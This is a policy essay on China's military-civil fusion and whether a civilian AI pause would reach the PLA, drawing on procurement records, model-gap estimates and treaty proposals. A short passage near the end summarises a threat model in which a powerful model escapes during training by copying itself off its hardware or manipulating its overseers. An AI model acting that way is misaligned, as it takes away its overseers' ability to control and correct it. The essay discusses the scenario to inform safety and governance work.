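# Military-civil fusion and the reach of a civilian AI pause in China

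## Military-civil fusion and what a pause would have to cover

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese Communist Party's strategy of sharing technology, firms, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. "Spin-on" brings civilian technology into military service, and "spin-off" takes military technology to civilian markets. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) named artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies where the strategy may have the greatest effect.

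Military-civil fusion complicates any attempt to slow AI in China by regulating companies. A civilian pause would be a Chinese order or commitment that stops or slows commercial developers' training of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Under fusion, those developers can also supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Party's armed forces. A pause might stop their military work too, or it might contain a military exemption, a stated or tacit term that excludes military and security work. China had no such pause in force in early December 2026, and its officials had rejected calls for one, so any account of its effects is conditional.

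### From a Soviet-style defence industry to a national strategy

China modelled its defence industry on the Soviet Union's. State-owned factories designed and built weapons to state orders, held monopolies and had little reason to innovate. In the 1980s the government switched some of this capacity to civilian goods, but this brought little commercial technology into the armed forces. Private firms played only a small part. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*, letting them bid for defence orders was mostly talk until mid-2016, when Beijing published a list of sectors in which it wanted them to take part.

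Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, had already used the phrase "military-civil fusion". CSIS's *China’s Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* notes that under Xi it replaced an older official term, "civil-military integration". *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, an essay from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, dates fusion's elevation to a national strategy to 2015, when Xi promoted it at the annual parliamentary session and again before the military leadership. The 13th Five-Year Plan of March 2016 gave fusion its own subsection, with the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In January 2017 the Party set up a central commission to coordinate the work, with Xi as director and the premier among his deputies. The provinces then created their own commissions, each with an office for daily business.

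American officials described military-civil fusion as compulsory. Mike Pence, then vice-president, said in October 2019 that companies in China must by law share their technology with the military. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said the same in January 2020, and restrictions on Chinese students and on investment followed that year. Stokes (2024) was more guarded in later testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, describing a programme that seeks to appropriate "select" private advances and whose scope "remains ambiguous in practice".

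Meanwhile, Beijing began dropping the phrase "military-civil fusion" from official documents. It had appeared in the premier's annual work report since 2014, but Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* noted its absence in 2020. The five-year plans of 2021 and 2026 also omit it. Companies became wary of the phrase too. The Wire China's *China’s Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found listed firms obscuring the name of a state-run fund that invests in technology with both military and civilian uses.

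The essay in The Diplomat treats the silence as concealment, and most of its evidence is solid. The phrase "military-civil fusion" stayed in the Party's charter after the 2022 revision. Shandong province's fusion office was still at work in 2025. A national research centre and the navy's submarine academy founded a marine laboratory in Qingdao that later dropped the phrase from its name but kept working on anti-submarine technology. The essay's claim that an unpublished national fusion plan almost certainly exists is weaker, because it rests on a line in the appendix to one province's plan.

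Concealment also has limits, because the policy itself is published. Chapter 56 of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which China issued on 13 March 2026 and EUCLERA translated into English, covers "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". In it, the government commits to coordinating military and civilian planning, sharing resources between the two sides and improving "the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilian sources. *China Pursues ‘National Strategic Integration’ for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian research institute MP-IDSA, describes this newer formula as the successor to fusion. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* treats chapter 56 as the fusion chapter and identifies its promise of "green channels" for civilian technology as new.

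Tang takes the green channels as a sign of trouble, because planners would not need an exceptional route for civilian firms if those firms could already enter military programmes easily. The PLA's newspaper admitted in 2019 that uptake was slow or had stalled in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still streamlining the certificates that suppliers need. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence outlet, also finds a persistent divide between military and civilian actors after a decade of reform. We therefore cannot tell from the strategy alone how much of a given laboratory's work reaches the PLA.

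### Who commands whom

The Party leadership sits at the top of the Chinese system, and separate lines of command run down from it.

On the civilian side, the ministries of the State Council, China's cabinet under the premier, regulate commercial AI work. In October 2026, for example, the ministries of commerce and of science jointly proposed new controls on technology exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A civilian pause would most naturally come from this side of the state and take a similar form, with a list of technologies, a threshold and a duty on firms.

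The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which makes the military's rules. The premier and his ministers are outside this chain of command. The 2026 plan restates that the Party exercises "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and that ultimate responsibility rests with the commission's chairman.

A pause whose terms mention only "commercial" and "military" work would leave the position of China's security services unclear. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Both are formally ministries of the State Council, but their work is neither commercial nor part of the PLA, and they take political direction from the Party. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* places the national security system under a Party body, the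 Central National Security Commission. Stokes thinks that China's domestic surveillance apparatus, with its vast stores of biometric data and its work on image recognition, probably helps advance the PLA's reconnaissance systems. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported an essay in which the minister of state security set out six principal risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. A ministry with that worry could favour tight limits on public chatbots and still want the best available models for its own use.

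All these lines of authority lead to the Party leadership, and to Xi personally. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* describes a ten-year project to bring national planning, security strategy and control of technology under his direct authority. The leadership could therefore bind companies, the army and the security services at once, while an order from a single ministry would have a much narrower reach.

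### Training, adapting and building narrow systems

"AI development" covers several kinds of work, and they differ in what they need.

Training a new frontier model begins with pretraining, a long run that builds the model's basic capabilities and uses large amounts of computing power. Post-training then refines how the model performs particular tasks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects new US limits on remote access to advanced chips to hit the big pretraining runs behind flagship releases. He expects American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models to be felt sooner, in the post-training behind intermediate releases. A person familiar with operations at Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, said that losing all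 access to overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu, another leading developer, was already behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model in November, and one source said the new limits could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports are about chips, not a pause, but they suggest that limiting large training runs can delay new flagship models while refinement of existing models continues.

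To adapt an existing model to military use, engineers train it further on military documents, connect it to military databases and software, and install it on machines that the PLA controls. This takes far less computing power than pretraining. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, the PLA can do this work without the developer's help or knowledge.

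Narrow military AI does one job, such as recognising targets in images or steering a group of drones. Stokes lists maintenance, electronic warfare and simulation among the PLA's other interests, and singles out drone swarms as an area where the military could quickly apply private-sector skills. Writing in February 2024, he expected AI to bring mostly narrow, incremental military changes in the near and middle term, and general, perhaps revolutionary changes later. He cautioned that there was little public information about fielded systems.

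A hypothetical company, Lantern, shows how one developer can carry out these activities separately. Lantern runs a public chatbot, owns a cluster of 50,000 advanced chips and sells to the PLA. It uses most of the cluster to pretrain its next flagship model. A small team adapts the current model for a PLA logistics unit, which keeps a copy on its own servers and uses it to draft supply plans. Another team uses a few dozen chips to train an image model that detects vehicles in drone footage.

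Suppose a ministry now orders commercial developers to stop training frontier models. Lantern ends its flagship training run. Its chatbot stays available to the public, because running a finished model involves no new training. The logistics unit keeps its copy of the model and can go on adapting it, using its own staff if the order bars Lantern's engineers from helping. But the copy will become outdated without a successor. The drone team can continue its work because its model is far too small to meet a frontier threshold.

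A wider order could bar Lantern from all AI work. That would take its engineers off both PLA projects, but Lantern would also lose the chatbot and every civilian customer, and the logistics unit would still have its copy.

The cluster poses a harder problem. Suppose the PLA rents its idle chips and pays Lantern's researchers to finish the flagship run under a secret contract. The run is now a classified programme, meaning AI work that the military or the security services run or commission in secret, but the people, machines and model are the same. An order that forbids an activity, such as any training run above a given size, would cover this work if the order also bound the PLA, but an order that applies only to commercial development might not.

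### A pause China orders and a pause it agrees

China could order a pause on its own. The Party would then set the terms, could change them at will, and would not have to tell any foreign government what the PLA did during the pause. The military exemption could go unstated, because an order to companies would not have to mention the PLA.

The mood in Beijing is currently against a general slowdown. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow itself down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the official reply was hostile. Chinese advisers have been calmer but hardly more receptive. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory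 committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Neither position rules out a pause after a serious accident, but both suggest it would be narrow.

A pause agreed with the United States would work differently. Each government would be giving something up in return for the other's restraint, so each would have reason to ask what the other's military was doing. Negotiators would have to write in a military exemption, refuse one or knowingly leave the question open, and their choice would also apply to classified American programmes. They would also need a way for each side to verify that the other was complying. The two governments' current dialogue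 is far more modest. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes exchanges on testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

Under either arrangement, the actual reach of a civilian pause would depend on which training runs it stopped, which military projects rely on those runs, and what the PLA and the security services could continue with their own people and computers.

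The other question is whether a rival would believe that China had paused. Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". His phrase covers any project with ties to the Party, whether a company or an army institute runs it. Qian doubts that measured capability alone drives such judgements; she thinks that American perceptions of threat strongly influence them. If she is right, China could stop every frontier training run on its territory and still fail to convince Washington. A rival could also make the opposite error and trust a pause while a classified programme continued.

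## The view that military research would continue during a civilian pause

Some American critics of AI agreements expect China's military research to continue during any pause, whatever Beijing tells its companies to do. They base this on how the Party governs and on the nature of the technology, and conclude that the United States should not slow down in return for a Chinese promise.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They write about AI arms control in general and do not discuss military-civil fusion or a civilian pause, but most of their argument applies to both.

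### Selective enforcement and a technology with two uses

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies more or less obey the treaties the United States signs because its legal system enforces the terms. In China, they say, politics comes before the rules, and Party members will make sure that inconvenient limits have no effect. They write that Beijing "intends to cheat" and cite as evidence its record in trade agreements, where they think China took the benefits and used state power to prevent enforcement.

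Proponents of this view also argue that China would have a motive to continue military research. It trails the United States in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the United States while China's own work continued. Under a civilian pause, Beijing could enforce the order against a well-known chatbot company and leave an army institute alone.

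The second half of their case concerns the technology. In nuclear arms control, negotiators set a ceiling on missiles or warheads, and each side checks the other's stock. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI this way. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no change in any inventory. At Lantern, the hypothetical developer, an inspector would see the same racks of chips whether they were training a shopping assistant or a targeting aid. The things that matter are computing time, model parameters and engineers, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings.

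They disclose that Anthropic's Claude model largely wrote the part of the essay containing this passage on verification, using ideas developed in conversation with one of them, and that they edited the result. The passage asserts that checking is almost impossible but doesn't examine any particular method of inspection.

Dodge and Hochberg also take little reassurance from AI being labelled civilian. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg expect AI to follow the same course wherever a government is determined to use it for war.

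### How agreements fail

*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market R Street Institute shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, describes two ways a limit on technology can hurt the side that complies with it.

One possibility is that a country openly leaves the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and for about a decade it appeared to work. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction. The remaining members had spent years designing their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

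The other risk is secret defection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street Institute considers this the worse outcome, because the countries that complied did not see it coming. It expects AI to carry both risks, since AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and a research programme that broke an agreement would look the same as one that kept it. It still favours talks with China, including crisis hotlines and voluntary norms, as long as they do not turn into binding limits.

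A military exemption fits neither case exactly. If negotiators wrote the exemption into the terms, the PLA could keep training models without breaking the agreement. The objection would then be that Washington had made a bad deal, which better inspection would not fix.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as telling a public event on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he told a Breitbart News audience in Washington that day that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. He indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country.

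Bessent expects no Chinese pause at all, civilian or military. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports talks on slowing AI, points out that he based his refusal to pause on China's refusal, so Chinese cooperation could in principle change his answer, though it might not. Anyone who still opposed a pause after China had stopped its companies would need another reason, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that stopping the companies would not stop military research.

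The record since September shows that China is not the only reluctant party. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that at Shenzhen on 19 November Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. Some Chinese scientists go further than Xi. The researcher Yi Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. But Yi does not speak for the government, and Xi did not offer a pause.

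### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Applied to a civilian pause, it runs as follows:

1. The Chinese leadership ranks military modernisation above a pause in commercial AI.
2. Military-civil fusion gives the military a route to civilian chips, staff and models.
3. No independent court or newspaper in China would expose a military exemption.
4. Therefore a civilian pause would restrain only the visible part of Chinese AI work.

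There is good evidence that China's leaders give military modernisation a high priority. The defence publisher Janes (2026) reads the new five-year plan as intended to accelerate it. Xi has set the PLA a modernisation goal for 2027, and CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. AI is part of the programme. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes a summit in Spain in February 2026 at which a Chinese arms control official said that his country "will advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. He also promised to avoid an arms race. This evidence shows that the leaders care a great deal about military AI, but not how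 they would choose if a pause conflicted with the military programme, because they have not yet faced that choice.

Some versions of the premise about fusion are much stronger than others. Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, claims that under Chinese law anything private companies develop in AI automatically belongs to the PLA. That is hard to reconcile with the certificates and special channels that private suppliers still need before they can work for the military. The argument works equally well on Stokes's narrower reading, in which the military takes only some private advances, because it requires only a usable route from companies to the military. Recent reporting on PLA interest in commercial models, such as *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), suggests that such a route exists.

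Premise 3 is true of courts and newspapers inside China, but foreigners can also expose military work. Two committees of the US House of Representatives produced that report, which used Chinese procurement records to show that the military had sought servers able to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. A secret project would leave fewer such records. The premise therefore supports the narrower claim that outsiders would learn of some exempted work late or not at all.

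Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion that a pause would stop "only the visible part" may understate its effect. The visible part includes the large commercial training runs that produce China's best-known models. If the PLA depends on those models, stopping the runs would also slow the PLA, and premise 2 would then count partly against the conclusion.

### A weak version and a strong one

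People who say that military research would continue may mean either of two things, and the evidence for one does not establish the other.

In the weak version of this view, the army institutes keep their budgets, computers and staff, and continue their existing work. Proving this would require evidence that the PLA has its own projects that do not depend on new commercial training runs, and that the pause order does not cover them. The first part is easy to believe, because adapting open-weight models and training narrow systems require no new frontier runs.

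The strong version adds that the pause would give the military more resources, because chips and engineers that companies could no longer use would move into classified programmes. Supporting this claim would require signs of an actual transfer, such as new military leases on commercial data centres, researchers leaving companies for defence institutes, or a large training run continuing under a different owner. Evidence that the PLA could take these resources would not be enough.

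Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies use 90 units of computing power for AI development and the military uses 10. Under the weak version, a complete commercial stop leaves the military with its 10 units, and the national total falls from 100 to 10. If the military instead takes over a fifth of the companies' share, it gains 18 units and ends with 28. The national total still falls by almost three-quarters, but the military has nearly three times as much as before. A rival worried about China's overall progress might welcome either outcome, but one worried about the PLA would have reason to prefer no pause to the second outcome.

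Dodge and Hochberg come closest to the strong version when they write about China trying to speed up while everyone else slows down, but they do not explain how this would happen or cite any transfer. R Street Institute and Bessent do not make this claim. The weak version is therefore much better supported, although it gives Washington a weaker reason to refuse a pause.

### Whether the argument proves too much

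Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed an entire class of missiles, and American inspectors confirmed this on site. The Soviet Union had no independent courts or free press for most of its history, and its leaders also put their armed forces first, so these conditions are not enough to make a limit worthless.

Dodge and Hochberg would probably accept much of this consequence. They describe Soviet and Russian compliance with arms control as extremely poor, and they follow the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful limits between adversaries of this kind are politically impossible. The history of the 1987 treaty also gives their view some support. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile. China had never joined and so was not bound by it. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows,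 according to Pentagon report* (2026) reports that China built the world's largest arsenal of ground-launched missiles in the prohibited range while the two powers held back.

Their better reply is that inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they can count missiles. That may be right, but the argument would then depend mostly on whether anyone can devise a way to check AI work, and only partly on how closed the Chinese state is.

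The historical cases are less helpful on that point than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to act. Japan left the naval treaty openly. Only the biological weapons case depended on successful concealment, and that convention had no inspection system.

Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including remote access and chips already sold, which assumes that governments can track hardware to some extent. They could answer that denying chips mainly requires control over factories in allied countries, whereas checking a pause would require access to data centres in China. They could add that even denying chips, the easier task, is going badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination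 of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips.

### Whether a frightened leadership would exempt its army

The reach of a pause would depend partly on why Beijing ordered it. If the aim was to protect jobs or win relief from American chip controls, the leaders would have no reason to include the army. If they feared losing control of advanced AI, they would have reason to include it, because a model that escaped control in a military data centre would endanger them at least as much as one in a company's. *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculates that the Party could halt AI permanently if its best advisers judged AI the greatest risk the Party faced and the leadership believed them.

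Some people inside the military appear to share this worry. Rong and Hu (2025) discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large-scale computer wargame. They asked whether humans could truly control a system more capable than themselves, and said the question deserved deep reflection. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese defence experts doubted the PLA could develop trustworthy AI and were concerned about its testing standards. Leaders who listened to such people might be especially unwilling to exempt the army from a pause.

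The same article also supports those who expect an exemption. Rong and Hu want the PLA to treat AGI as a priority, and they close by urging it to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with the technology. An editor's afterword adds that nobody can halt technological development. A person can fear both AI and falling behind, and the second fear is a reason to continue military research. The Party may also be less afraid of systems that it commands. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably see a reckless American laboratory as the main danger, because they believe they have their own laboratories under control. They could be even more confident of their control over an army institute.

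The closest thing to a test of this view came when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. If his account is right, Beijing accepts at least one limit on its army's use of AI. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a statement from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the military.

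Even on Bessent's account, the agreement covers how armies use AI in operations and does not restrict which models they train, so it is weak evidence about whether Xi would stop military research. A published order from the Central Military Commission to halt large training runs would be much stronger evidence that he would. Dodge and Hochberg might discount even that, since they expect the Party to ignore its own rules when it suits. In that case no Chinese document could count against their view, and evidence against it would have to come from inspection or from intelligence inside the programmes.

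## The view that slowing commercial laboratories would slow the military

Military-civil fusion also supports the view that a civilian pause would slow the military. If the PLA gets its best models from commercial laboratories, stopping those laboratories would end its supply of better ones, whatever Beijing intended for the military.

McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at CSET, state this dependence most clearly in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). To their knowledge, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. They also find that the PLA uses those models for military purposes. They conclude that slowing the laboratories by restricting their chips will "ultimately also hamper" the PLA. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* likewise warns that relaxing chip controls would help China's military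 AI.

The evidence of military use comes mostly from procurement documents, dozens of which name DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. A request shows what a unit wants but not what it has in service, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that these documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. They also use the word "ultimately" without saying how long the effect would take.

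### From chip controls to a pause

McFaul and Bresnick write about American export controls and do not discuss a Chinese pause. Some works that deal directly with slowing AI also do not cover how a pause would affect the PLA's supply of models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is about an American slowdown, and *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause* is about whether China could bring about a worldwide halt. Applying the dependence argument to a Chinese pause therefore requires an inference beyond what these sources cover.

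Like chip controls, a pause could slow the military by slowing the commercial laboratories it relies on. A PLA unit waiting for a better DeepSeek model will have to wait longer whether a chip shortage or a ministry order delays the model. A pause could have a stronger effect while it lasted, because it could stop frontier training runs altogether, whereas companies under chip controls can still train more slowly on older, domestic or smuggled chips.

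However, a pause would not affect the PLA's own hardware. McFaul and Bresnick describe two ways in which American chips help the Chinese military. The PLA adopts models that companies trained on the chips, and it tries to buy the chips directly. Export controls act on both, but a pause on commercial training would act only on the first, and the companies' chips would still be in China.

A pause would also differ from export controls in who could lift it. Washington imposes export controls and Beijing cannot remove them, but a pause would be Beijing's own choice, so it could end the pause early, exempt one company or approve a single training run for a military customer. The more the PLA depended on commercial models, the more reason Beijing would have to do so. That dependence is therefore a reason to expect a pause to slow the PLA while it lasted, but also a reason to doubt that Beijing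 would maintain it.

An international agreement would discourage a reversal without ruling it out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early. He assumes that the signatories could not switch off each other's AI infrastructure, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing.

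### Freezing capability without removing it

A pause would stop new models from arriving, but the PLA would keep every model it already had. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Alibaba could not recall those copies even if ordered to, and developers outside China could go on improving them.

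Foreign models would also remain available. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work.

The PLA could also make better use of models that are already public. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, one PLA laboratory asked for chips to support research with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 32 billion. Alibaba had released a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the month before, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The smaller models may have suited the job. But a unit that uses smaller models could improve its tools for some time by moving to larger public ones, so a pause would at first matter most to units that already use the best models.

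The freeze would be less complete if the order stopped only pretraining, because post-training could continue. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Chinese companies may divide their computing differently, but if the pattern is similar, much of the improvement in models would continue under such an order. Finke similarly notes that if an agreement capped training compute, better data and algorithms would still produce better models.

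### Which military uses would suffer most

Cyber operations probably have the most to gain from a better general model. The British and American government institutes that test AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber work a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

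If a pause had stopped Chinese development at the end of June 2026, a PLA cyber unit that relied on Chinese open-weight models would have been left with GLM-5.2. The institutes call their results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. The tests also do not show how much of Kimi K3's improvement came from general ability rather than training aimed at cyber tasks.

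Document and intelligence analysis would lose less from a pause. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract key facts, answer questions and draft documents, and existing models can already do much of this. According to Recorded Future, the PLA wants its intelligence tools to make the work faster, cheaper, more accurate and larger in scale. It could get much of the speed and cost savings from the models it has. A better model would help most with accuracy, because current ones still invent facts, and analysts using a frozen model would have to keep checking its output.

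Support for command decisions depends partly on commercial progress. A commander using a model to compare plans would benefit from better general reasoning. But the system would also need up-to-date reports from military sensors, secure links, accurate records of the PLA's own units, and officers who trust its advice, none of which a new commercial model would supply.

Recognising targets from drones depends least on the most advanced commercial models. An image recogniser learns from labelled pictures of the relevant vehicles or ships, taken with the kind of camera or radar it will use, and a better chatbot does not provide those pictures. A general model might, however, help coordinate a group of drones by turning an order into tasks for each machine. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

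Apart from the cyber tests, this ordering is based on how such systems generally work, not on measurements of PLA equipment. If it is right, a rival worried about Chinese cyberattacks would gain more from a Chinese pause than one worried about drones.

### How far Chinese models trail

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Later in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk estimated it at six to seven. Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, show an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

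The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026) suggested that it could reach nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Part of the support for this projection is weak. The article treats an Epoch AI finding of six to seven months as a measure of general ability, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber skills. The gap in those skills had earlier been narrowing. UK AISI found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

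China is much closer on one measure. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. But a small difference in scores may not mean a small difference in ability, and results vary greatly with the test. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 32 on a revised index later that month, against 58 for the leading American model. The revised index gives 60% of its weight to private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot easily train for. A gap of about seven months is therefore a more reasonable working figure than near-equality.

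### If American open-weight models kept improving

If China stopped all frontier development when its models were seven months behind American ones, and American companies continued, the Chinese models would be 19 months behind after a year. The PLA would be that far behind only if it had no better models to use, and American open-weight models might be better.

If the best American open-weight models trail the American frontier by a constant *L* months, and *L* is more than seven, then after *t* months of a Chinese pause the best model available to the PLA would trail the frontier by 7 + *t* months or *L* months, whichever is smaller. If *L* were 12, American open-weight models would overtake the Chinese ones after five months, and the PLA's lag would then stay at 12 months instead of growing to 19 after a year. The pause would still set the PLA back five months relative to the frontier,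 but extending it beyond that point would not increase the lag.

The value of 12 is only an illustration. American open-weight models have tended to trail Chinese ones, which suggests that *L* is above seven. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, while an open-weight Qwen model released days earlier scored 145.3. In late November 2026, the strongest open-weight model was still a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among smaller models, the Americans had caught up. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, had just matched a Qwen model that was several months old.

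American companies could also publish less. Google, for instance, had not released a new generation of its open-weight Gemma models since April. The PLA might also hesitate to rely on American models for sensitive work. Many of the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, although Recorded Future's finding suggests this preference has not kept foreign models out.

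Some of the PLA's loss would also be temporary. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the actual gap, if its laboratories could not closely follow American work. The laboratories follow it by training on the outputs of American models, adopting methods that American companies have already proven and reading published research. If American companies kept advancing during a Chinese pause, Chinese companies would have many proven methods to adopt when they resumed, and could probably make up part of the lost progress by advancing faster than they did before the pause.

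## The view that limits should follow computing power, whoever owns it

Both views so far depend on what would happen to the PLA if China stopped its companies. Some people who want an international halt to frontier AI would instead limit every training run above a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), whether it was run by a company, a ministry or an army institute. Smaller runs would remain legal, so most narrow military AI would not be affected.

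Aaron Scher of MIRI and his colleagues drafted a treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would cap training compute and track AI chips to check compliance. Scher and his colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that verification could leak sensitive information. They still prefer it to a race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

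### Why the owner would not matter

People who hold this view mainly fear losing control of a very capable model, and an army that trained one would face the same technical problem as a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the US government taking over AGI development. She warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape before training finished, by copying itself off the project's hardware or manipulating its overseers. She therefore wants the project to set risk thresholds at which work must stop, and to let both engineers and leaders call an emergency halt. She also wants it to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, in case AGI proves too dangerous to build.

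Her project is American. In a PLA project, military security might make an escape harder, but secrecy would keep out independent researchers who might notice something was wrong.

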